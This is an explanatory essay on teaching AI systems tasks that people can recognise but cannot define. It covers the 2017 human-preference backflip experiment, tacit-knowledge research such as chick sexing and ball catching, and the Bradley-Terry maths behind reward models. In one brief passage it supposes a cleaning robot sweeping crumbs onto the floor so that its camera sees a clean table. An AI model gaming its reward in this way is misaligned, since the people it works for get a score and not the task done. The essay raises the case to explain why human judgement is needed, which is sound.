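# Specifying a task through judgement when people can recognise it but cannot define it

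## Recognising, describing and performing a task

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A person watched about 900 pairs of short video clips of the robot moving and picked the clip in each pair that came closer to a backflip. The researchers gave the robot no formula for a backflip and no demonstration of one.

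A specification is whatever tells a learning system which behaviour people want: a formula, a demonstration, a description in words, or a set of judgements. Judgement is unusual because the evaluator (the person or model that judges the behaviour) may be unable to define the task or perform it. The backflip has become the standard example. OpenAI's 2017 announcement *Learning from human preferences* describes it as "simple to judge but challenging to specify", where "specify" has the narrower sense of writing the goal out by hand. Many household tasks seem similar. Most people can recognise a clean table or a properly scrambled egg on sight, but would struggle to define either in terms that a machine could measure.

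### Three abilities that come apart

Knowing what a good backflip is can mean being able to recognise one, say what makes it good, or perform it. Ordinary skills show that these abilities are separate, though they are easy to treat as one because the same person, such as a good gymnastics coach, may have all three.

*Acquired and congenital disorders of sung performance* (Berkowska and Dalla Bella, 2009) reviews studies that measured the pitch of untrained singers from recordings. In one study, 15 people sang a familiar song slowly, and 13 of them did about as well as professionals. The other two each sang more than ten intervals wrong by over a semitone, the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. Yet both could hear that they sang out of tune, and they got 93% right when listening for wrong notes and bad timing in unfamiliar melodies, against 88% for a group of university students.

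A person can also perform something that they fail to recognise. About 4% of people have congenital amusia, a lifelong difficulty that mostly affects the perception of pitch. In another study in the review, people with amusia heard two tones and sang them back. Their voices rose or fell in the right direction, but they could not tell whether the second tone had been higher or lower. The groups in these studies were small, though, and the two abilities tend to go together. In one experiment, 9 of 11 people with amusia sang badly, and those who heard pitch worst also sang it worst.

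Stating how a task is done is also separate from doing it. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes an experiment in which 100 people took a typing test and then had 80 seconds to fill in the letters on a blank keyboard. They typed 72 words a minute with 94% accuracy but placed only about 15 letters correctly. Gordon Logan, the psychologist who supervised the study, remembered typing classes that began with pupils memorising the keyboard. A pupil who had only memorised the keyboard could state where every key was but could not yet type.

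Catching a ball is a stronger example, because skilled catchers explained how they did it and were wrong. Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, asked 18 people who considered themselves above average at ball games how they knew whether to run forwards or backwards for a ball coming straight at them. Only one mentioned the cue that catchers use, the changing angle of their gaze. He was a physics graduate student who worked it out during the interview, and he still described its use incorrectly. Some of the others put their skill down to "experience". The rest said they judged by the highest point of the ball's flight, which cannot be right, since fielders set off in the correct direction before the ball gets there.

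Catchers watch the ball and run at a speed that keeps their angle of gaze rising, but more and more slowly. If the angle starts to drop, the ball will land in front of them, and if it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over their heads. Anyone can learn to recite this rule in a minute, but it probably will not help them catch. Just after a catch, some people confidently chose a description of their own gaze that would have guaranteed a miss. A robot programmed to follow that description would miss the ball.

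People can also recognise what they cannot state. Reed and colleagues cite a 1967 experiment in which the psychologist Arthur Reber showed people strings of letters that followed hidden rules. The participants learned to tell strings that obeyed the rules from strings that broke them, but could not report the rules. They were not entirely unaware of the rules, though, since people in later work could largely pick out the letter pairs and repetitions that mattered when experimenters pressed them to guess. MIT News' *How some skills become second nature* describes a newer experiment in which people learned to classify images that each had only one relevant side. With training, their eyes settled on that side without their being aware of it. Philosophers and psychologists call this sort of knowledge tacit.

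Everyday examples show that a person can define a task without being able to recognise when it is done correctly. Singing in tune means staying close to the written pitches, and a person with amusia can learn that definition and explain it to somebody else, but still be unable to tell whether a singer meets it.

These cases do not establish that recognising, describing and performing a task are fully independent abilities. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* argues that skill outside the laboratory depends on knowledge that people can put into words: a coach's instruction picks out the right action, such as a tennis backhand, and practice then makes it precise. When Christiano and colleagues hired people to judge Atari video games, they gave them written criteria for each game and told them to play it for five minutes first, because short clips mean little to someone who has never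 played. Some practice at a task and some explanation of it evidently improve recognition. The claim that matters for machine learning is only that people can recognise a good performance well enough to judge it, even if they cannot describe the task well enough to teach it by formula or perform it well enough to teach it by example.

### What a learning system needs from people

The backflipping robot learned by reinforcement learning, which DeepMind's announcement of the work, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), describes as learning "by trial and error". In reinforcement learning, the policy is the learned rule for choosing actions. A robot's policy takes in the current positions and speeds of the joints and outputs how hard to drive each motor. The reward function is a rule that gives each moment of behaviour a number.

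Training starts with a more or less random policy, so the robot flops about. The reward function scores what happens, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that lead to a larger total reward more likely. This repeats thousands of times. The total matters because actions often lead to reward only later. Crouching may bring no reward itself, but the robot can't jump without it, and an algorithm that counted only the immediate reward would never learn to crouch.

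People tell such a system only what counts as success, and it works out for itself how to achieve it. Using the same training settings, Christiano and colleagues got the same simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, to travel to the right in one experiment and to do backflips in another, because the evaluators preferred different behaviour. A person who has never done a backflip can therefore help teach one. But the training depends heavily on the reward function, since nothing else in it distinguishes a backflip from a fall.

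Someone who can state what makes a performance good can write the reward function as a formula. This works well for running, where forward speed is most of what people care about, and the standard simulated-robot tasks of 2017 used simple functions of distances, positions and speeds. It works much less well for cleaning a table, because the formula has to use the robot's sensor readings and no sensor measures cleanliness directly. An engineer might settle for rewarding a camera image without crumbs, but a robot could then score well by sweeping the crumbs onto the floor. Christiano and colleagues said they looked beyond formulas because a simple reward function that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well without doing what the person wanted.

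A task can also be described in ordinary words, but only to a listener that understands them. The team gave its hired evaluators a sentence or two describing each task, which the robot's learning system could not read.

Someone who can perform the task can give a demonstration, a performance for the system to learn from. The system can use it in two main ways. In imitation learning, it learns to do what the demonstrator did in each situation. In inverse reinforcement learning, it infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour, then trains on that function by trial and error. Either way, the demonstrator doesn't have to say what they are doing, so a demonstration can convey the kind of knowledge that the typists and ball-catchers had. This works very well for many tasks, and it is a common way to teach robot arms.

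### Why a demonstration is sometimes unavailable

Christiano and colleagues pointed out that some behaviour is hard for any human to demonstrate, such as the movements of a robot with "many degrees of freedom but very non-human morphology". Such a robot can move in many independent ways, for example by bending individual joints, and its body is shaped very differently from a human's.

Someone who wants to demonstrate a backflip for such a robot could try steering it by remote control, but every joint would need a command at every moment. The simulated robots in the 2017 experiments took between about ten and forty actions a second, depending on the task. Hopper has only three motors, but a person would still have to set all three many times a second through a somersault, without being able to feel where the leg was. Better controls do not fully solve this. *DITTO (2024)*, a paper on teaching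 robots from human movements, notes that remote-control devices usually do not share the robot's shape, so operators need long practice or must already be experts.

The other possibility is to have the robot watch a gymnast. This runs into what roboticists call the correspondence problem. *Human to Robot Whole-Body Motion Transfer (2019)* describes it roughly as follows: given a human who moves from a starting posture through a series of intermediate poses, the robot must find actions for its own, possibly very different, body that lead through corresponding poses. It is hard to say which poses correspond. A gymnast swings both arms up, drives off two legs, tucks the knees and opens out to land, but Hopper has no arms and only one leg. Somebody has to decide which features of the gymnast's movement belong to the backflip and which belong to having a human body, because this cannot be determined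 from the video alone.

This obstacle can be overcome. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Behaviors from a Single Video Demonstration Using Human Feedback*, got Hopper to learn a backflip from a YouTube video of a person doing one. The video supplied the target behaviour, but they found the mapping between the two bodies "ambiguous", so they relied on people to recognise when the robot's movements matched the person's. Evaluators compared a snippet of the video with a snippet of the robot and rated the similarity from 1 to 5, 365 times.

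The same team ran a test in which the demonstration came from another simulated Hopper, so the bodies matched. With 350 human ratings, the robot did two backflips in eight seconds, while a robot that learned from 350 comparisons and no video did one. One count per method is weak evidence, but it suggests that a demonstration, where one exists, can make each human judgement more useful. However, the team produced this demonstration by training a Hopper on a hand-written backflip formula and filming the result, so someone without a formula could not produce one the same way.

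Nine years after the backflip, correspondence between bodies is still an open problem. In *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026) surveyed attempts to reuse what one robot has learned on a robot with a different body. They note that even for a goal as simple as lifting a cup, changing the number of fingers can change which grasp works. They conclude that the field has not yet established what data to collect, or which representations to scale up, to learn such correspondences in general. The 2017 argument has held up fairly well, since the problem remains in systems far more capable than Hopper.

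### Specifying a task by judging it

Some people can neither write a formula for a good backflip nor demonstrate one, but would recognise one if they saw it. Christiano and colleagues' first aim was to handle such tasks, where people "can only recognize the desired behavior" and may be unable to demonstrate it to the machine. They also wanted a method that non-experts could use, that scaled to large problems, and that did not waste the evaluator's time.

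Recognition can be enough because the robot produces the performances by trial and error. The evaluator only has to watch what the robot has just done and judge it, without having to imagine, describe or perform a backflip. Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to watch, so the team used the judgements to train a reward model. This is a learned reward function that predicts what the evaluator would prefer and scores the rest of the robot's behaviour in their place.

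In this arrangement, the evaluator's judgement is the only source of the goal. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that the algorithm therefore does only as well as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. Whether judgement can communicate a goal depends on three questions. What does an evaluator know if they can tell a good backflip from a bad one but cannot say how? How do judgements convey that knowledge to a machine when each is only a choice between two clips? And when is the resulting behaviour what the evaluator wanted?

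## Knowledge that cannot be put into words

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. *The Tacit Dimension* (2009), a reissue of his book from the 1960s, opens with the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example was recognising a face. Most people could pick out a friend from thousands of strangers, but their description of the friend would also fit many of those strangers.

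### Particulars and wholes

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, explained this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. Someone who recognises a friend attends to the whole face, which Polanyi called "focal" awareness. They must also see the eyes, the mouth and the gaps between them, but they use these particulars to see the face and do not attend to them separately. Polanyi called this "subsidiary" awareness. People can report what they attend to but often cannot report what they rely on, so they recognise the face without knowing which features they used.

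Focusing on the parts of a skill can also disrupt it. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, gave the example of a pianist who concentrates on his fingers and can no longer play. If he was right, asking experts how they do something draws their attention to things they can use only while attending to something else, so we should expect poor answers.

People easily notice some particulars once somebody points them out, but others may never reach consciousness. Polanyi cited an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify the syllables when asked. Another psychologist disputed the result for years before confirming it in 1960.

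Polanyi also claimed that stating such knowledge may not help anyone to acquire it. A cyclist who starts to tip to one side has to steer into a curve on that side. If *a* is the angle of imbalance and *v* is the speed, the radius *r* of the curve should be proportional to *v*²/*a*, so doubling the speed at the same angle requires four times the radius. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this formula.

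Tim Thornton (2020), in *tacit knowledge*, doubts that recognising something always depends on awareness of something else, as Polanyi claimed. People may recognise a colour without relying on anything else about it, and if every recognition depended on some further awareness, it is hard to see where the chain would end. Polanyi eventually counted traces in the brain as objects of "subsidiary awareness". Preston (2022), in *Gestalt Epistemology*, objects that "awareness" means nothing if it includes these traces.

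Thornton also points out that someone can attend to a feature without having a name for it. A person might recognise their raincoat by the way the sleeve meets the shoulder. Even if they don't know the tailor's word for this, they could point to the sleeve and say that it looks like *that*. This seems right, and it matters for evaluators, who may be aware of what they like about a robot's movement but have no word for it.

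### The police picture kit

Polanyi himself described a police method that lets witnesses convey a face without describing it, which looks like a counterexample to his claim. The British police kept a file of 550 slides of facial features, such as different eyes, lips and chins. The witness picked the slides closest to the face they remembered, and the police combined them into a picture. The CIA's *The Identi-Kit* describes a similar kit, which broke the face into parts such as hair, brows, eyes, nose and lips. If witnesses can convey a face this way, perhaps they could always tell what they knew and only needed a better way to express it.

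Polanyi mentioned the file to show how many elements go into recognising a face, and he thought the picture it produced was only one clue among others. But in the same paper he answered two similar objections, and both answers also apply to the kit. One objection was that scientists can study a skilled movement and identify its parts. He replied that the performer could already make the movement before the study, but could not have named its parts then. In the same way, a witness knows the face before anyone shows them the slides.

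The other objection was that people successfully teach skills, so they must be able to convey what they know. Polanyi answered that the pupil has to discover something the teacher could not say. The witness similarly has to match a remembered nose to one on a slide, and probably can't explain how they do it either.

I think these replies save the claim that people know more than they can tell, but they weaken it. The reply about movement studies shows only that a person could not tell at the time, with the means they had. As Preston notes, somebody else might still be able to specify the features. The reply about teaching applies to all communication, since even the reader of a plain description has to match words to things. Polanyi accepted this and called wholly explicit knowledge "unthinkable". But if nothing can be told completely, the argument no longer explains why a face is so much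 harder to convey than a telephone number.

Kits for building a face from separate features proved unreliable. Newer systems such as EvoFIT do better by showing the witness whole faces. The witness picks those that look most like the culprit, the software combines them into a new set, and the process repeats. This supports Polanyi's view that people see faces as wholes. A witness can also convey a face by choosing between examples, even if they could neither describe it nor build it from parts.

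### Wittgenstein on games

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), sections 66 to 71, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look at the things people call games and see whether they have anything in common. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball at a wall has nobody to beat. Patience has only one player. Some games take skill and others depend on luck. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities but no feature shared by all games. He called these similarities "family resemblances", because members of a family can resemble one another in build, eye colour or walk without all sharing any one trait.

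Polanyi's witness relies on features that they cannot report. Wittgenstein argues that there may be no common feature to report, even for someone who notices everything. People explain what a game is by describing a few games and adding that these "and similar things" are games. He does not regard this as a poor substitute for a definition in the speaker's head. A person can tell a friend to stand "roughly there" without having an exact boundary in mind, and the friend will know what to do.

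The lack of a feature common to all games doesn't imply that no rule could sort games from other things. One could list every sort of game and define a game as anything on the list. Wittgenstein dismissed this as playing with words, and it does seem empty as an account of what games share, but it would be a perfectly good rule for a computer. A more serious difficulty for rule-writers is that people keep applying the word "game" to new activities, and the edges of the concept are blurred.

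Wittgenstein may also have been wrong about games, his own example. The philosopher Bernard Suits argued in *The Grasshopper* (1978) that playing a game is a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Critics dispute whether that covers everything people call a game, but it illustrates why failing to find a definition is weak evidence that none exists.

### Sexing day-old chicks

Chick sexing is a good test of both claims, partly because philosophers have often used it as an example of knowledge that experts cannot explain. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feeding them, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. In the 1920s, Japanese specialists worked out how to tell a newly hatched chick's sex from its genital region. Professionals sort about 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for about half a second.

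The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades to see what distinguished male from female chicks in a published set of pictures. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) watched Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. He circled the "bead", a bump about the size of a pinhead. Once they knew where to look, the researchers saw that the male's bead bulged outwards, whereas the female's was flat or curved inwards. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it was right.

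They then tested whether words could pass this on. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing sorted 18 pictures, half of them male. The pictures were hard cases, taken from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. Half of the novices then spent about a minute reading instructions to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A round, full swelling like a ball or a watermelon meant a male. A flattish one, or a pointed one like an upside-down pine tree, meant a female. The instructions included sketches of each. All 36 then sorted the pictures again in a new order. Nobody received feedback on their answers.

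The novices who read the sheet improved from 60.5% to 84%. Those without instructions fell from 59.0% to 54.1%, so a second look at the pictures does not explain the gain. Five professionals, who had worked full-time for an average of 24 years, scored 72%.

Biederman and Shiffrar also compared how often novices and professionals got each picture right, to see whether both groups found the same pictures difficult. The correlation between the two sets of scores was .21 before the instructions and .82 afterwards, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together and 0 that they had no such relation. I find this more informative than the gain in accuracy, because novices could have improved by some method of their own. Instead, they made the same mistakes as the professionals, which suggests that they were using much the same feature.

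This counts against some of what Polanyi believed. He wrote in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that what students learn when they practise identifying diseases, rocks and animals "cannot be put into words, nor even conveyed by pictures". A few sentences and sketches conveyed a good deal of what the chick sexers knew. The professionals' special knowledge did not include the ability to see which grey blob resembled a watermelon. The novices already had that ability, though Polanyi could reply correctly that they still had to use it for themselves.

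Wittgenstein's description doesn't fit the common chicks either, since most of them differ in one respect that a person can point to, but it may fit the rare ones better. The sexers said they learned many "types". One put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers match a bird to a remembered type when the shape of the bead isn't clear, and each type may have its own identifying marks. But a chick's sex doesn't depend on how it looks, and sexers sometimes settled a disagreement by cutting the bird open. There is no similar way to check whether an activity is a game, which raises the question of whether people sometimes create a standard through their judgements when they seem to be applying an existing one.

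### Limits of the chick experiment

The professionals' 72% was far below what they achieved at work, so the result does not show that a minute of reading can replace years of practice. About half of the difference came from the choice of rare types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type was, the professionals scored 84.1%, the instructed novices 89.8% and the novices before instruction 65.3%. They guess that the rest came from using still pictures. A sexer with a live chick can vary the pressure of their fingers and watch the bead change shape, and none of the professionals had seen pictures of chick genitals before. In one picture, the angle made a female's bead appear to bulge outwards, and all five professionals got it wrong.

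The sexers estimated that it took them about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy on live birds, but two to six years to reach their best, which averaged 99.4%. The extra accuracy was worth the effort financially, since one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake. Much of the time spent reaching their best went on very rare types. The instructions therefore gave novices the part of the skill that covers most birds, and probably much less of the part that takes years. They also taught nothing about how to hold the chick.

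The study also had only five experts. When the researchers split them randomly into two groups, the groups' scores had a correlation of only .57, so the experts' average is a rough guide to what chick sexers in general find hard. The two sets of novices came from different universities, which could explain some of the difference between them. Carlson had also marked the bead on these same 18 pictures before the researchers arrived at their rule, so a test on new pictures would have been more convincing.

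At least some of the experts could also explain their decisions better than the usual story suggests. They already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". None of the sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed remembered simple diagrams from their training, but Thornton, who relies on a history by the chick sexer R. D. Martin, reports that learners often used diagrams and later stopped needing them. Training may have varied between schools.

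### Whether recognition rests on cues

Chicken sexers sometimes report that they just see the answer. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey quotes one who recalled, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." Experienced bird-watchers can similarly identify a distant bird from its overall look, which they call its "jizz", when they cannot make out any individual features. Horsey argues that such recognition is more likely to depend on separate cues, which people process too quickly and automatically to notice, than on the whole appearance at once.

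His main evidence comes from reading. Fluent readers feel as though they take in a word at a glance. In the experiments he describes, people saw a question such as "Is it a flower?" and then a word. They often wrongly said yes to "rows", which suggests that they had turned the letters into the sound of "rose" before getting to the meaning. They were unaware of doing this. Recognising a bird might likewise seem immediate but depend on its tail or wings.

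Horsey also describes a group of bird-watchers who gathered to see a wading bird whose jizz none of them recognised. When it came close, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail. He offers this as a warning against relying on jizz, but it also supports his argument, because losing one feature had changed the overall impression the bird gave.

The argument from reading is still an analogy. Letters are separate marks that an experimenter can swap one at a time, and Horsey has no comparable experiment on birds or aircraft. The chick study is the best direct evidence, because describing one cue to novices led them to make the same mistakes as the experts. It is weaker evidence about the rare birds, which sexers may recognise by their resemblance to particular birds they remember.

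Polanyi could accept most of this. He never denied that people rely on a face's features to recognise it, and he thought that analysing a skill could help in training. Horsey's account adds that teaching directs a learner's attention to the right cue, and that unconscious learning then takes over. This would explain how a beginner could benefit from the word "round" and an expert could later be unaware of using the cue.

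### Four meanings of "cannot articulate"

Writers often mean different things by "tacit knowledge". Gourlay, in *'Tacit knowledge'*, counted eight uses of the term in empirical research alone. When someone says they cannot put into words what makes a performance good, four possibilities matter for specifying a task.

People who can recognise something but cannot define it may not have put their knowledge into words yet. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) uses "relational tacit knowledge" for what people could describe if somebody made the effort. Much of chick sexing is knowledge of this kind. Carlson could point to the bead, and he recognised the rule as soon as the researchers drew it for him. Beginners lacked a good instruction sheet until two psychologists wrote one.

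The person may also never be able to work out the answer by introspection, although an observer could. Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, gives the example of a cyclist who follows laws without knowing them and a physicist who writes them down. Reed and colleagues provide strong evidence for this. The ball-catchers they interviewed gave wrong accounts of what they did, though psychologists could describe it correctly. Horsey gives a practical case from 1940, when Britain needed people who could recognise enemy aircraft. Skilled enthusiasts did not know how they had learned or how to teach others, so trainers had to develop their methods partly by trial and error, whereas soldiers today learn specific cues.

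Sometimes a person can describe something well, but not in terms of the variables a machine measures. The chick instructions worked because the readers knew what a watermelon looks like. A simple program that received only the brightness of each dot in the picture could not have used them. Somebody would first have had to define a bead, and then roundness, as patterns of brightness. This obstacle depends on the machine as much as on the person, and a machine that can interpret both text and pictures may not face it.

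The strongest meaning of "cannot be put into words" is that no finite rule could capture what the person knows. Malik attributes something like this to Polanyi: that some knowledge can't be put into statements by anyone under any circumstances. None of the experiments here support this claim. It is hard to see how any experiment could, because a failure to find a rule might only mean that nobody has looked hard enough, so the case for it has to be philosophical.

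Thornton discusses a passage of Wittgenstein in which a pupil learns to add 2 and does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. A teacher could give him another rule for applying the first one, but he might misunderstand that too. Thornton concludes that every explicit rule depends on people sharing a way of applying it. He may well be right, but the argument applies to adding 2 as much as to recognising a face, and adding 2 is easy to program. The argument therefore can't explain why some tasks are much harder to specify than others.

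Face-recognition software also gives a reason to doubt that recognition is beyond any finite rule. The software is itself a finite rule, although it may consist of millions of numbers that nobody could read as a definition of a face. The same would be true of a reward model that had learned to score backflips. Such a model could still fail on cases that people would judge correctly, so these examples don't prove that a finite rule can match human judgement everywhere, but they suggest that what people usually lack is a rule short enough to state and understand.

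The difficulty with the backflip was mainly a mismatch between words and measurements. Most people could say that the robot should jump, turn over backwards once and land on its foot, but Hopper's learning system took in numbers about the robot's body, not sentences. Part of the difficulty was also that nobody had yet translated the description into a formula, since Gandhi and colleagues later used a hand-written one. An evaluator choosing between two clumsy attempts might have relied on cues they could not name, much as the catchers did. Nothing about the task suggests that a backflip is impossible to define with a finite rule.

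## How comparisons taught a robot to backflip

A choice between two clips gives a learning system very little information, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano and colleagues turned such choices into a reward for every moment of the robot's movement.

Other researchers had already tried this on simpler problems. In the closest earlier work, by Riad Akrour and others, the evaluator compared whole performances, and the reward function was a weighted sum of hand-written features. The 2017 team replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and the whole performances with short clips. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group, using less than ten times as much human time.

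### The training loop

As Hopper flops about under its random starting policy, the software records the state of the robot's body and its action at each moment, then cuts the recording into clips of one to two seconds. For the simulated robots, clips last 1.5 seconds and cover 15 to 60 moments, depending on the task.

In the interface Leike and colleagues show in their announcement, the evaluator watches two clips and presses one of four buttons: left is better, right is better, it's a tie, or can't tell. The software stores a choice as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each, and discards the pair if the evaluator can't tell. A tie is still useful because it is evidence that the two clips, perhaps both of a robot lying on its side, deserve about the same reward.

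These votes train the reward model, a neural network that takes in the robot's state and action at one moment and outputs a number. For the robots, this network had only two layers of 64 units. The policy then trains on these numbers as it would on a hand-written reward function. As the policy changes, the robot moves in new ways, and the evaluator compares clips of the new movements.

An evaluator can start comparing clips before the robot can do a backflip. At first, they might prefer a clip where the robot tips backwards to one where it falls forwards. Later, they might choose between two jumps that both turn halfway. Once tipping backwards earns a reward, the robot does it more often, which gives the evaluator better attempts to compare.

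Practice, judging and fitting run at the same time, so the robot keeps moving while the person decides. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons were between clips of the random policy. The team then asked for comparisons less and less often, reaching half the initial rate after two million steps of practice. They wanted a usable reward model early but needed to save some comparisons for movements the robot would only make later.

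OpenAI reported that the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which ran much faster than real time. The reward model scored all of this practice. If the backflip clips lasted 1.5 seconds, like those in the other robot experiments, the 900 pairs people compared came to 45 minutes of footage, or about 1% of the practice.

### From choices to rewards

Call the clips A and B, and suppose that the reward model gives the moments in clip A a total reward of *a* and those in clip B a total of *b*. The method assumes that the evaluator chooses clip A with probability

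*P* = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

where exp(*a*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *a*. Equal totals give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards 1 as *a* pulls ahead of *b*. Only the difference between the totals matters. Adding the same amount to both leaves the prediction unchanged, so the comparisons cannot fix a zero point for the rewards. The team simply shifted them to have an average of zero.

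If clip A has a total reward of 1.2 and clip B has a total of 0.2, the probability that the evaluator chooses A is exp(1.2) / (exp(1.2) + exp(0.2)) = 3.320 / 4.541, or 0.731. If each clip contains 30 moments, A's total might come from a steady reward of 0.04 at every moment or from a burst of reward during a jump. A single comparison can't distinguish these, because the evaluator judges the clip as a whole. It takes many comparisons to train the reward model on which moments matter. If the robot is rotating backwards in most of the clips the evaluator chooses and in few of those they reject, the model can fit the choices by giving backward rotation a high reward.

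People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious, but under the formula, an evaluator almost never chooses the worse clip when the difference is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that evaluators follow the formula 90% of the time and choose at random between the two clips the other 10%. In the example, the probability of choosing A becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.708.

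To fit the reward model, the software needs a measure of how badly it predicted each answer. The team used the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

loss = −[*m* ln *P* + (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *P*)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and *m* is 1 if the evaluator chose clip A, 0 if they chose clip B and ½ if they called it a tie. With *P* at 0.708, the loss is 0.35 if the evaluator chooses A, as the model predicted, and 1.23 if they choose B. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of the losses over all the comparisons. When the evaluator chooses B, the adjustment raises the rewards for moments like those in B and lowers them for moments like those in A. A tie moves the two totals closer together, because the loss for a tie is smallest when *P* is one half.

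The table gives the same calculation for other differences between the totals.

| Difference in total reward | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring clip | Chance if 10% of answers are random | Loss if the evaluator chooses it | Loss if the evaluator chooses the other clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.35 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.907 | 0.10 | 2.38 |
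| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.950 | 0.05 | 2.99 |

In the bottom row, the allowance for mistakes reduces the loss for one slip on an obvious pair from 10 to 2.99. Without it, training would shrink the predicted difference between a good clip and a terrible one to make the slip less improbable. But the allowance also means that once the reward model is very confident about a pair, a contrary answer barely changes the model, even if the evaluator was right.

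The team assumed that every evaluator answered at random 10% of the time on every task, but real mistakes may follow a pattern, as when an evaluator consistently mistakes a forward somersault for a backward one. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, uses the same formula and warns that a system may infer people's preferences badly if it has no information about how they are irrational or biased.

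### Where the formula came from

Psychologists worked out the basic idea ninety years before the backflip. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone used paired judgements to measure qualities that no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that someone who compares the same two specimens several times does not always choose the same one, because how good each specimen seems varies a little from one occasion to the next.

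Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart two specimens are. If a person's impressions of each specimen vary along a bell curve, the gap can be calculated from how often one specimen wins. In the simplest version of his model, a specimen that wins 84% of the time is about 1.4 units better, where one unit is the standard deviation of the impressions a specimen makes. If a person always chose the same specimen, the answers would show that it was better but not by how much. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone called his unit "frankly subjective", but said his method still allowed formal checks of internal consistency.

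His model assumed that someone would judge each pair many times. Hopper's evaluator normally saw a pair only once, so there was no proportion to calculate. The neural network makes up for this by treating similar moments alike, so choices between different clips of similar movements provide much the same information as repeated choices between the same two clips.

The formula is named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explained that he became interested in the subject through tests of taste, smell and other sensations. Sensations have no natural scale, and people's senses tire, so people find it easier to judge a few samples at a time. In the Bradley-Terry model, each item has a positive number for its worth, and the chance of choosing it is its worth divided by the pair's combined worth. Christiano and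 colleagues used exp(*a*) as the worth of a clip.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already proposed the model for chess in the late 1920s, and today's Elo chess ratings are closely related to it. The difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win, much as the difference between two clips' total rewards predicts which one the evaluator will choose. Bradley noted that his model and Thurstone's give very similar results in practice, citing a test that used comparisons of typewriter carbon paper.

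*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty justifications for the formula, and one of the simplest uses odds. Suppose people choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1, and B over C at odds of 3 to 1. It seems natural to expect them to choose A over C at 6 to 1. If each item has a single strength and the odds always multiply like this, the Bradley-Terry formula follows.

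Real people may not behave like this. An evaluator might prefer clip A to clip B, B to C and C to A, and no set of rewards can match all three preferences. Bradley found that the model usually fitted his data on foods and consumer goods. When it didn't, one of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and people may have judged it on that. Similarly, an evaluator might judge most attempts at a backflip by how far the robot turns, but judge an attempt where it lands on its head by the landing.

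Pooling several people's choices can also hide what each of them wants. In an example Bradley gave from the 1952 paper, two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. One judge chose the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons, while the other chose it in 7 of 10. Across both judges, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 times. His test showed no clear preference in the combined choices, but a marked disagreement between the judges. A reward model that learns from several evaluators has the same problem, because it gives each moment only one number.

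### Choosing which clips to show

An evaluator's answer is of little use if the reward model could already predict it, so the team trained three reward models and asked evaluators about the pairs on which their predictions differed most. To find these pairs, the software drew ten times as many as it needed and had all three models predict the evaluator's choice. Each model learned from its own random sample of the comparisons, which left out about 37% of them, and the software used those left out to check that the model wasn't just memorising answers. The average of the three models served as the reward.

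Suppose the three models predict that the evaluator will choose clip A with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The comparisons so far evidently don't settle which clip is better, and either answer will count against at least one of the models. If all three predict 0.5, the average is the same, but the clips are more likely to be about equally good, and asking about them would add little.

Choosing pairs by how much the reward models disagreed didn't always help. In the team's tests, the method did better on some tasks with pairs chosen at random. The team called their selection rule a crude approximation, and said that ideally the software would estimate how valuable each answer was likely to be. Disagreement is a poor guide to that value when the reward models disagree about something that makes no difference to what the robot should do.

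### Why the evaluator compared clips

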